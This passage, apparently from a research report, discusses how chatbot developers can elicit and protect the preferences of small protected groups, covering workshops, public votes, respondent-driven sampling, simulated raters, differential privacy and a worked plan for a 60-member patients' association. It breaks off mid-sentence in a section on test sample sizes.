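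Before the session, participants rated each answer from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and gave their reasons. They then discussed the answers for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again, without seeing one another's ratings. Two researchers turned the objections into rules. For example, one participant's complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The researchers merged similar rules and asked outside experts to check them against the participants' words, which left 38 rules.

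The table compares these with the rules developers had published for three chatbots. It shows the percentage of each set that fell into three of the researchers' ten categories.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Impartiality | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 21.3 |
| Helpfulness | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 19.1 |

The researchers had chosen the conversations for their potential to offend, yet most of the participants' rules did not concern offensiveness. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that their five years as a software engineer made them ineligible. Participants objected that the chatbot could not know this and might discourage someone from applying. Latino participants asked that chatbots never call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

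Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. The participants also judged conversations that other people had selected, and they never talked to the chatbot themselves.

In a study that Gadiraju and colleagues published in 2023, 56 people with disabilities in 19 focus groups questioned a chatbot about disability, then discussed and annotated its answers. They rarely found an answer blatantly offensive. More often they recognised subtle stereotypes that a filter for insults would miss, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or who needs a non-disabled person to rescue them.

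### Public statements and votes

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

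An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 85% of the other would score 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, enough to pass the cut-off of about 0.723.

The formula protects large opinion groups but not a group that makes up half a percent of the population, which would have about five members in the sample. If all five changed their votes on that statement from agree to disagree, the score would fall only to about 0.76. A "pass" vote lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, so a rule that only people with a certain illness understand would probably be rejected because everyone else would vote "pass". A patients' association could avoid both problems by holding the vote among its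 own members.

The researchers had started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and another that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Neither appears in the final list, although the developer's list had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. A public vote can therefore leave some minorities with less protection than the developer had given them.

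Disabled people fared better. Three participants' statements about disability became one principle, which favours answers that disabled people can easily use and that show understanding of their needs. The developer's list had no similar principle.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained one model on the public's 75 principles and another on the developer's 58, keeping everything else the same. The two performed about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. On a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was especially large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the new principle may explain it. But according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an account by the company that trained the models, the improvement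 was also especially large for physical appearance, which the public's principles do not mention. Human raters found the public model very slightly more harmful. (The 22-point gap in their scores means that the other model would win about 53% of comparisons.)

Nobody knows how disabled participants voted, because the researchers chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group. They wanted to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone.

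### Letting participants choose the criteria

In both of these projects, the researchers decided a good deal in advance. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, tried to leave more to the participants, who were 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India. The task was to decide by which qualities one should judge a chatbot that teaches history. It had four stages:

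1. Participants learned the method with examples from an unrelated subject.
2. They talked to the chatbot about any historical topic they liked.
3. They labelled its answers in their own words and grouped the labels.
4. They met to agree on the most important qualities and define them.

The MIT group settled on six qualities and the Indian group on eleven. Both wanted sources and empathy, but only the Indian group asked that the chatbot challenge false premises and avoid telling people how to think. The groups also used the word "bias" differently, which a developer who only counted labels would have missed. Indian participants mostly meant religious or colonial bias, while the MIT students stressed race and culture.

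Soni and colleagues stress that neither group represented a wider community, and they did not train a model on the results. The task also takes practice. At first, some participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", which describe an answer's structure rather than its values.

### Finding members without a list

Community organisations are the usual way to reach people who aren't listed in any register. *Queer in AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer network of about 870 people in more than 47 countries. The network's 2021–22 survey had 252 respondents, 26 of whom were asexual. Google's 116 safety raters for LaMDA apparently included one asexual person. But everyone in the network has some connection to AI research, and its activities require English, so its members' preferences may differ from those of other queer people. For its public vote,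 Anthropic considered recruiting through such networks and asking recruits to suggest others, but chose a representative sample instead.

Asking for proof of membership can drive people away. Queer in AI pays application fees for graduate students without demanding extensive documents. When it asked recipients about universities' fee waivers, 10% mentioned the fear of outing themselves. An organiser who accepts people's word may admit a few impostors, but for most workshops that is probably a smaller problem than driving members away.

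Respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced in 1997, lets researchers reach people beyond an organisation's own members. Researchers start with a few people and give each one numbered coupons, typically three, to pass on to others in the group. The recruits receive coupons in turn, and participants earn a small reward for each person they bring in. If everyone recruits two people, five starters become 75 participants after three rounds. The researchers don't need names, because the coupon numbers show who recruited whom.

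People who know many other members are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give each participant a weight of one divided by the number of members they know. Suppose 40 participants each know 20 members, and 30 of the 40 prefer plain answers. Another 20 participants know only five members each, and five of the 20 prefer plain answers. Without weights, 35 of 60 people (58%) prefer plain answers. With weights, the share is

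(30/20 + 5/5) / (40/20 + 20/5) = 2.5 / 6 = 42%

The correction changes which side has the majority. It is valid only if participants report their contacts accurately, choose at random whom to recruit, and belong to one connected network. People with a rare disease may never have met another patient, and migrants from one country may not know those from another. The standard method also assumes that the sample is a small part of the group, which is impossible in a community of 200.

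Tests of the method have been discouraging. Goel and Salganik simulated it on 85 known networks in 2010 and found that its results varied far more than published margins of error implied, even when all of its assumptions held. In 2012, McCreesh and colleagues tried it in rural Uganda, where they already had data on the whole target population of male household heads. The weighted estimates were closer to the truth than the unweighted ones only about a third of the time.

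These errors matter less to a developer who wants to hear about as many problems as possible than to one who needs to know which of two answers most members prefer. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) similarly recommends using focus groups to identify specific harms and surveys to reach more people.

### From a workshop remark to a test question

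In this invented example, 12 people with an inherited metabolic disease that makes fasting dangerous meet to discuss a chatbot.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| A member's remark | "It kept sending me to my family doctor, and I'm the one who has to explain the illness to her." |
| First draft of a rule | Do not refer people with this illness to their family doctor. |
| Rule after discussion and medical review | Answer everyday questions directly and suggest a specialist clinic for further advice. If the user cannot keep food down, tell them to go to hospital at once. |
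| Test question | An invented traveller with the illness asks how to plan meals for a ten-hour flight. |
| Conditions for passing | The answer gives a plan without long gaps between meals, and does not merely refer the traveller to a family doctor. |

A chatbot following the first draft could have discouraged someone from seeking urgent help, so the group adds a second question in which the traveller has been vomiting since morning. The chatbot passes only if it sends the traveller to hospital. A third question checks that the chatbot doesn't apply the rule to everyone. In this one, the traveller has an ordinary cold and no rare illness, so a referral to a family doctor is fine.

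The organiser deletes the remark, and the developer receives the rule and the questions, none of which describes a real person. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) similarly combines lay and expert knowledge to test health chatbots. Community members contribute data, and the criteria for judging answers draw on both their views and those of specialists.

Forty such questions would measure the pass rate to within about 15 percentage points, so they would reveal only a large improvement. The developer must also keep them out of the training data, or the model could pass by learning the answers.

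### Four ways to use the results in training

The group's rule can become a principle in a constitution, the list of principles that guides some models' training. In the method that Huang and colleagues used, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle drawn at random, and these picks serve as preference data. With 75 principles, each one guides about one comparison in 75. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns the illness, the rule is applied to a relevant prompt only about once in 75,000 comparisons. The group should therefore supply prompts too, and ask the developer to apply the rule whenever the illness comes up. Anthropic made a related mistake in its experiment by using the same prompts for both models, although some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

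Members' reasons can also be useful. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic's current constitution relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, and that the company uses it to create training data and rank answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a way to draft a constitution from people's reasons for their choices and general statements of their values. The method selects general statements partly by how close they are to the centre of everything people wrote, as a rough sign of consensus. In a national sample, this would tend to discard a small group's unusual values, so the method would make more sense with statements from the group alone.

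A rubric, the second option, is a list of specific checks that a grader applies to each answer, like the conditions for passing in the example. It leaves less to the grader's interpretation than a principle such as "be considerate to people with rare illnesses". In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public described the outcomes they wanted a chatbot to achieve or avoid in conversations about mental health, and experts wrote a rubric of rules to meet those goals. A small group could likewise describe the outcomes it wants and work with a doctor or lawyer it trusts to write the rules.

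Members can also write comparisons. If each of the 12 people in the example invents 25 questions and the group agrees on a better and a worse answer to each, the developer gets 300 comparisons it can use directly in ordinary preference training. Because the group agrees on the answers, no comparison records one person's choice. Members also write the answers themselves, so they don't have to choose between two that both miss the point. But 300 comparisons would have little effect among hundreds of thousands of others, so the developer should use them to train a separate adapter for members or give them extra weight on questions about the illness.

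Finally, members can run their own red-team exercise. They decide what to look for and record each faulty answer with a better one. A hired red team with no members of the group could easily look for the wrong things. The developer can train on some of these pairs of answers and keep the rest as tests. In 2023, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues reported on a workshop where queer participants discussed "bias bounties", which reward people for finding harmful behaviour in AI systems. The participants questioned who would own such a scheme and whether it would work, and the researchers concluded that communities should own the bounties.

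### Dominant voices and hidden disagreement

A few confident people can dominate a meeting. In a 90-minute session with six people and eight conversations, each person has less than two minutes per conversation. Private ratings before and after discussion, which both STELA and CALMA collected, at least show whether quieter members agree. Smaller meetings help too. The students in CALMA met in person in a group of six and found the discussion helpful for reaching consensus. Twelve of the Indian participants met online and were divided. Some blamed the lack of time and others their own inflexibility.

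Queer in AI originally had a president and officers. After two years it replaced them with an open structure in which any member can help organise, because it decided that no person or committee could represent such a varied community. But according to Ovalle and colleagues, experienced organisers still have considerable influence, and newcomers can find the loose structure hard to follow.

Writing a rule also discards information about how many people want something and how strongly. Huang and colleagues gave every principle equal weight, though participants surely cared about some more than others. Peter and Devlin criticise both their project and STELA for combining people's opinions into a single set of general principles, which leaves little room for conflicting views. Suppose seven of the 12 people with the metabolic disease want a chatbot to be frank about life expectancy, and five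 never want to hear about it unless they ask. The rule "be frank" would serve those five badly. The group could instead ask the chatbot to check what the user wants to know. The group could also mark each rule as essential or desirable, and report whether nearly everyone or only a narrow majority supports it.

### Exposure and strain

Participants in STELA used two letters instead of their names, but the moderator and the other participants could see them on video. That is reasonable for a group of 12 women from across the United States. In a people of a few hundred, others would recognise a face or voice, and the published quotations could identify speakers to people who were not there. A small group can meet by text, publish its rules without quotations, and let each participant remove anything that might identify them. Queer in AI takes similar precautions. It requires no registration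 for most of its events, deletes names straight after the events that do require it, and does not publish exact counts below four.

Members who know each other may still pass on what they heard in a meeting. For people with the most to lose, such as migrants without legal residence, a private interview may be safer. In *What are human values* (2024), a language model interviewed 500 Americans about their values in particular situations. Interviews like these would spare members from speaking in front of others, but whoever operates the model would hold the transcripts.

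The work can also be unpleasant and badly paid. Bergman and colleagues paid each participant $150 for about two hours, or $6,600 in total, which is very little for a large company. They also removed the most toxic material and let people skip questions, which protected participants but made them less likely to find the worst faults. In a red-team exercise, members could decide for themselves how much abuse to read.

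Unpaid work can wear people out even when they believe in it. Queer in AI's organisers reported exhaustion and anxiety, and disabled and neurodivergent volunteers suffered most. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) warns that consultation can become exploitative without pay and a lasting relationship. If every developer consults the same small group separately, a few active members will repeat the same work. They could reduce the burden by writing one set of rules and tests for all developers.

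### When a developer ignores the answers

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 26 organisations whose guidance encourages giving affected communities a voice. However, Peter and Devlin point out that participants in projects like STELA and Collective Constitutional AI could give their opinions but had no power over the final model. After the public vote, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's 75 principles for its next models. That principle concerned respect for disability rights, so at least one minority gained something, but the company had no obligation to adopt any of the others.

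A developer may have good reasons to reject a rule. When legal and human rights experts reviewed STELA's rules, they found some conflicts between what participants wanted and other people's rights. But group members can't tell whether the developer's reasons are good or just convenient unless it explains them. Before starting work, members could ask the developer to promise to answer each proposed rule in writing and to publish the results of the group's tests for every new model. A lasting body such as a data trust would be better placed to enforce these promises than 12 people who met once.

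Queer in AI's record shows how much the outcome of giving advice depends on the institution that receives it. Most AI conferences and journals now let authors change their names on old papers, a change the network campaigned for with another group. Its guide to making conferences safer for queer people drew on many rounds of comments from members, but few organisers adopted it. The network also declined a request from a 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi to approve safety measures, partly because it did not want to speak for all queer people.

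A group that no developer listens to could train a model itself. Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a framework that lets any group write a constitution for an open model, one that anybody can download and modify. Members would choose the rules, but their version would not change the chatbots everyone else uses. They would probably need technical help, since Anthropic's team was not sure it could have trained its two models without working closely with the people who invented the method.

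## Can models or other people's data stand in for the missing members?

Language models can predict fairly well which of several chatbots a broad population will prefer. They are much worse at predicting what one person will choose, and they tend to make larger errors for less common groups. A developer who can't reach the members of a small protected group can therefore use a model to draft questions for them, but shouldn't rely on it to predict their answers.

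### How developers make substitutes

The simplest substitute is a simulated rater, a language model told to answer as a certain kind of person. The prompt may give only an identity, such as "a person with impaired vision", or a longer profile with age, job and values. A digital twin is a simulated rater based on one real person's earlier answers.

A developer can also collect judgements from a small sample of real people, fit a model to them and have it generate many more. *Beyond the Mean* examines how much such a model can recover about a wider population. The model might correctly estimate the share of people who choose each answer, but still get the links between people's traits and their answers wrong, or mispredict individuals.

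Other developers study a community's online spaces instead of asking questions, and treat the replies that members accept there as evidence of what members want.

### PRISM-X and its simulated participants

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries in 2025, two years after they had rated models for PRISM. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other, after talking to the models itself.

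The table shows how well each ranking matched the participant's. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite model | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own separate ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

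The last row is the fairest benchmark, since people don't answer with perfect consistency either. A tau of 0.11 means GPT-4o put about 56% of pairs in the same order as the participant.

GPT-4o did far better on the overall popularity of the four models, where its results correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or 0.99. But a random sample of 530 people would include only two or three members of the half-percent group, so GPT-4o could misjudge all of them with little effect on the overall result.

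The simulated users also favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or British immigration policy. Among real people, conversations about emotional wellbeing varied the most, but the simulated ones were all much alike. When GPT-4o ranked models after its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed top 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Randomising the order largely cancels this bias across thousands of rankings, but not across a handful.

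PRISM-X also tested how well other people's judgements can serve an individual. It compared two versions of a Llama model, one trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together and one that also learned each participant's own preferences. On a 100-point scale, participants scored the personal version only about 1.5 points higher on average. Most people therefore lost little when the model did not learn their individual preferences, though a few could still have lost a lot.

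### Portraits from the outside

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, they collected answers from members of the group, from outsiders imitating members, and from the models. They used six measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders', which made 24 comparisons per identity.

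When models were asked what life is like for someone with a particular identity, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to group members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, and in 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

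White people had the highest count, at 23 of 24, so the problem also affects groups that are not marginalised. Wang and colleagues suggest that it arises when outsiders mention an identity more often than members do. Online text is rarely labelled with its author's identity, so a model told to speak as a member draws on what members and outsiders alike have written about the group.

The models' answers also varied less within groups than people's did. 100 answers from either GPT model typically covered only three points on a five-point scale. The models often wrote about non-binary people having their pronouns ignored, while one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

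Prompting the model with a name common among Black Americans instead of the label "Black" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black Americans. This method wouldn't work for people with a rare metabolic disease or people without a residence permit, because no name is specific to either group.

The models did not imitate outsiders in this way when asked to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword it positively. Rating chatbot answers is closer to these tasks than to describing one's life, so the result is somewhat encouraging. But identity made little difference to the answers in these tasks, and the researchers tested these tasks only for race and gender.

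### Do newer models do better?

A digital twin is built from a person's own answers, so it cannot replace a member who has never answered any questions, even if some promising results for twins hold up. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes one such result, from an earlier project that built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins predicted 72% of further answers correctly, which was 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

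*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

The models also greatly exaggerated how well identity predicts people's answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. This fits the earlier finding about flattening, because if a model gives nearly all members of a group the same answer, most of the remaining variation is between groups. Stereotyping was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smallest one.

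In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a survey of over 17,000 Americans. Accuracy fell substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. Listing the same facts about respondents in a different order could change the estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the researchers saw too little improvement over time to expect the problems to disappear.

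Pew Research Center's tests had similar results. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* found that the simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

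The 2023 findings on stereotyping therefore still apply to several models in use in 2026, although these studies do not cover the strongest models released since. The individual predictions in PRISM-X may be easier to improve, because they came from GPT-4o, an older model, and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting relatively naive. A stronger model may also work out more of what an illness requires, but it would have to guess any preference that members have never written down.

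### Why small protected groups are the hardest case

None of these tests included people with a rare metabolic disease or migrants without legal residence, but we have good reason to expect larger errors for them. People who hide an illness or their legal status write little about it under their own names, while doctors, journalists and officials write a lot about them. Some communities also pass on knowledge mainly by speech. Wang and colleagues add that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

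Models also do better on questions that pollsters have already asked many people. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a synthetic poll came within 2.1 points of a real one on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but the result agrees with the other studies. Hardly anyone has asked members of a half-percent group which chatbot answers they prefer, so models may predict those preferences poorly.

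The lack of real answers also makes errors hard to detect. Suppose a simulator predicts that 80% of members prefer the plainer answer, but the true figure is 50%. If a developer asks eight members and applies the usual 5% significance test, the test has a 64% chance of missing this 30-point error. Asking 60 members would almost certainly reveal the error, but their answers would already give the developer a fairly good estimate for that question.

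### Turning 60 answers into 10,000

Generating more data from a small sample does not add members to it. If 48 of 60 members choose the plainer answer, the estimate is 80% with a standard error of about 5 points. A simulator fitted to their answers could produce 10,000 judgements with the same 80% share and an apparent standard error of 0.4 points, but the estimate would still depend on the same 60 people. Simulation is more useful for predicting members' answers to questions they were never asked, though those predictions need checking. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that recovery was worse for some identity subgroups.

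A synthetic population also inherits the gaps in its source data. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 imaginary Americans from census figures and personality research, collected 50,000 preference pairs from them and trained a model on those pairs. The census data listed only men and women, so the population had no non-binary people. The more educated simulated people benefited more from the training, but the researchers acknowledge that the synthetic preferences still need checking against real people's.

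### Learning from what a forum accepts

Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, infer preferences from replies that stay online and attract engagement. Their method has four steps:

1. Software turns posts and accepted replies into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For each new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts.
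3. It gives a possible reply a higher score if many accepted replies to those posts lie close to it.
4. It treats the higher-scoring of two replies as preferred, and a language model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation.

The score is the average of exp(−d² / 2σ²) over the accepted replies, where d is the distance to an accepted reply and σ controls how quickly that reply's influence fades with distance. With σ at 1, a reply at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from three accepted replies scores 0.70, while one at distances of 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.09.

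In seven Reddit communities, the score picked the reply that members preferred, as measured by their votes, 57% to 72% of the time. A reward model trained on human preferences did so 65% to 80% of the time. The score was more accurate where members agreed more strongly, so it is least useful for the disagreements that a small group most needs to show.

The researchers then applied the method to posts from eating-disorder support communities, including about 9.2 million from Reddit. Language models judged the results, after the researchers checked the models' judgments against those of experts on 200 examples, some from Russian-language forums. In 54% to 58% of comparisons, the models preferred the method's replies to those of a model trained only to imitate the posts. (For Reddit, the paper's table gives 53.8% and its text 58.8%.) The criteria were relevance and an authentic tone, so a harmful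 reply could win by sounding like the forum. Gerard and Volkova warn that the method copies a community's harmful norms along with its helpful ones.

They also warn that members who stay silent or leave do not contribute to the signal, although the resulting model affects them too. If other users drove away everyone who objected to diet tips, the forum would seem to approve of the tips. The researchers say small communities still need explicit human supervision. With fewer than 150 earlier posts, the second step would return all of them, so the method could no longer pick out similar situations.

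### Privacy risks of substitutes

A simulated rater built only from general knowledge exposes nobody, but it contains no new information from the members. Once a developer adds members' own data, the risk of exposure returns. A generator trained on eight people's conversations might repeat one person's unusual job, diet and home town in a "synthetic" conversation. Differential privacy could limit this, but with eight people the noise it adds would hide most of the group's preferences. A digital twin is riskier because it reveals more about a particular person as it becomes more accurate.

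EU law requires developers to consider synthetic data before using sensitive data to correct bias, but synthetic data still fall under the GDPR if someone can identify a member from them.

Copying posts from a support forum also counts as processing. A post about the writer's own eating disorder is health data if anyone can identify the writer, and a nickname may not prevent that. Someone who writes to fellow patients has probably not "manifestly" made their illness public. Gerard and Volkova worked with clinical experts, had approval from an ethics board and did not try to identify anyone. They argue that learning from existing posts avoids the consent problems of asking vulnerable people to rate answers, but this does not mean that the writers have agreed to this use of their posts. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting sensitive communities before deployment and letting people opt out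 where feasible.

### Drafts for members to correct

Wang and colleagues accept that substitutes can be reasonable when real participants would cost too much, in pilot studies, or when the material might distress them. For example, a model could sort through hundreds of hateful messages so that members read only a few.

Saving money is a weaker reason to use simulated raters for a small group than for a national survey. PRISM-X paid participants £12 an hour for sessions that took 52 minutes on average, so 60 participants would cost about £620. Finding members and earning their trust is harder than paying them, and simulated raters don't help with either.

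Drafting test questions is a better use of a model's broad knowledge. For the metabolic disease that makes fasting dangerous, a model could write 100 questions about travel, work and hospital stays. Members could then delete the unrealistic ones, correct the rest and add what is missing. The model doesn't need to impersonate a patient to write these questions. Wang and colleagues found that, for getting varied answers, random invented personas with details such as a pet or a favourite meal worked at least as well as sensitive identities. The organiser should ask members for their own concerns before showing them the drafts, because otherwise they may only correct the questions they are shown.

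## How should one choose among these methods for a given group, and check the result?

Most small protected groups should start with direct elicitation. A dozen members can tell a developer things it would not have guessed, and the developer needs no record of who they are. The other methods make sense when a particular problem remains. Differential privacy helps members publish figures without exposing anyone. Federated learning helps when several organisations hold answers they may not pool, and a data trust helps a group that expects to deal with developers for years. Language models can draft questions at any stage, but the answers must come from members.

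The group sizes in the table are rough estimates that nobody has tested as thresholds.

| Method | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves | Smallest group it suits | Whom members must trust | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Records can stay with their holders | The sample stays small, and results can leak | A few hundred people, spread over about 20 data holders | The data holders, and usually the server's operator | Moderate for large survey groups; none for a small protected group |
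| Differential privacy | Limits what a result reveals about one person | Noise, and exposure of what members have in common | About 60 participants for a few figures | Whoever adds the noise; nobody, if members randomise their own answers | Mathematical proof of the guarantee; little evidence on small groups' preferences |
| Data trust | Gives the group a negotiator and some control over later uses | Cost, and members who deal with developers alone | A few hundred people, or fewer if groups share a trust | The trustees | A few cases, none with preference data |
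| Direct elicitation | Reveals concerns that outsiders miss | Does not show how common each concern is | About a dozen participants | The organiser and the other participants | Several studies, mostly of broad groups; few trained a model |
| Substitutes | Save members time on drafting and sorting | Stereotypes, and no new information from members | Any size for drafts; no size for replacing answers | The developer and its model | Good evidence against replacing members |

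### A plan for 60 members

Suppose again that 1,000 residents of a city have the metabolic disease that makes fasting dangerous, and that 300 of them belong to a patients' association. The association could combine the methods as follows:

1. It recruits 60 members and keeps their names to itself.
2. Five workshops of 12 people write rules and test questions.
3. Each member makes 25 comparisons, for a total of 1,500.
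4. The association uses these to estimate how much weight members give to a few features of an answer.
5. It publishes the estimates once, with a total epsilon of 1 per member.
6. The developer tunes a separate adapter with them, and other members test the result.

The developer doesn't need the names, and a list of names can reveal more than its owner intended. Dasanaike (2026) inferred the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy (*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*). A list of names could therefore expose members of an ethnic minority even without group labels.

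With 60 people in the workshops, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them has a concern that 5% of the group shares. The organiser should ask for concrete requests, such as "Answer my question about meals before you suggest a clinic", because they are more useful to a developer than broad ones such as "be helpful". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued with how they rated answers. Knowing how important people considered broad qualities such as creativity or safety did not help predict which answers they would prefer. Concrete feedback from their other conversations improved the predictions, though only by 0.13 percentage points. People who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less.

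The 1,500 comparisons are too few to train a whole reward model, so the association starts with features that a developer has already learned from everyone's judgements. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) adapted such a model to a new rater with as few as 30 comparisons. Adaptation improved the model only when the features had been learned from data that recorded which judgements came from the same rater. Most of the raters were simulated, and each simply liked or disliked 13 features, such as length, so real people may need more comparisons. The developer can also add features by hand to capture preferences that nobody else has, such as a measure of whether an answer merely sends the user to a family doctor.

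Barreto and colleagues also show that adding raters helps more than collecting more comparisons from each one. If all 300 members of the association made five comparisons each, their 1,500 comparisons would be equivalent to about 833 independent ones, instead of the 259 calculated earlier for 60 members. But this would require every member to take part, leaving no one uninvolved to test the model.

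### One private release

The association limits the estimates to three features: length, technical wording and referrals to a family doctor. Members compare pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of these. For each feature, the association calculates how often each member chose the answer with less of it, then averages these shares over the 60 members. With the epsilon of 1 split evenly among the three features, the noise on each average has a standard deviation of

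√2 × (3/60) / 1 = 0.071

If members choose the less technical answer 80% of the time, the published figure will usually lie between 73% and 87%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 80% corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, while 73% and 87% correspond to differences of 0.99 and 1.90. This estimate is imprecise, but it clearly shows which way members lean. With ten features, the noise would rise to 0.24 and hide most preferences.

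Before publishing, the association should check that the estimates improve on a reward model trained on everyone. It can estimate the weights from 48 members, predict the choices of the other 12, and repeat this until it has left out each member once. If the group's weights do not help, it should give the developer only the rules and test questions. (The decision to publish also depends on members' answers, so strict accounting would charge a little epsilon for it.)

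This check matters because personal preferences have been hard to find in existing data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each rater's preferences into a shared part and a personal part. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions. When they planted an artificial preference that divided PRISM's raters into two opposed groups, the model predicted 83% of choices correctly, compared with 54% without it. The method can find a strong difference between groups but might miss a weak one. The two datasets mostly cover general topics, so members may still share clear preferences about questions on their illness.

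### A group of 20,000

A national group of 20,000 could recruit 1,000 raters. If each made five comparisons, the 5,000 comparisons would be as informative as about 2,800 independent ones, over ten times as many as in the plan for 60 members. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and the tighter accounting for many results, the group could also publish shares for 32 features with noise of about 3 percentage points on each, less than in the smaller plan.

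The developer could also try a separate reward model for the group. In one of Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, separate models overtook shared ones when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the training data. The developer can choose this share, so a thousand members in a pool of 5,000 would make up 20%, however rare they are in the population. Since the advantage appeared in only one task, the developer should try both designs.

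Federated learning becomes realistic if, say, 20 or more regional associations hold the answers. The group could also compare members by age or language, but that needs many more judgements. Three age groups and two languages make six combinations, so a test that needs 194 independent judgements per combination needs 1,164 in total.

### A group of 40

A group of 40 should normally skip the reward estimates and published percentages. Estimating the share who hold a single view to within ten percentage points would require answers from 29 of the 40. If only 15 take part and all agree, publishing the result reveals every participant's answer to anyone who knows who took part.

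Private interviews or one or two small meetings can still produce rules and test questions. The group can also conceal its identity by wording its rules to cover a larger group. For example, a rule for "people who must not fast for medical reasons" protects members without naming their disease. Patients with the same disease in other countries might join the work, although their health systems and wishes may differ. Members can then check the model by discussing its answers to their test questions and deciding together whether each answer passes.

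### A group that refuses

If a group refuses, the developer should not try to learn its preferences by other means, such as inferring them from chats or simulating members. If individual members share their own judgements anyway, the developer should not present those judgements as the group's.

The developer can do some work without data from members, such as having doctors test the model with invented patients. It can also let every user choose shorter answers or fewer referrals. It should report that it has not tested the model with the group.

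### How many judgements a test needs

The simplest measure of success is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which members prefer the new model's answer. The comparison model should have had the same training without the group's adapter, because otherwise general progress could look like a benefit to the group. In the PRISM analysis by Chen and colleagues, a better model of everyone's ratings improved predictions by 1.11 percentage points, over eight times the largest gain from information about individuals.

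Measuring a win rate to within ten points takes about 96 independent judgements (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10²). Telling a true win rate of 60% from an even split takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

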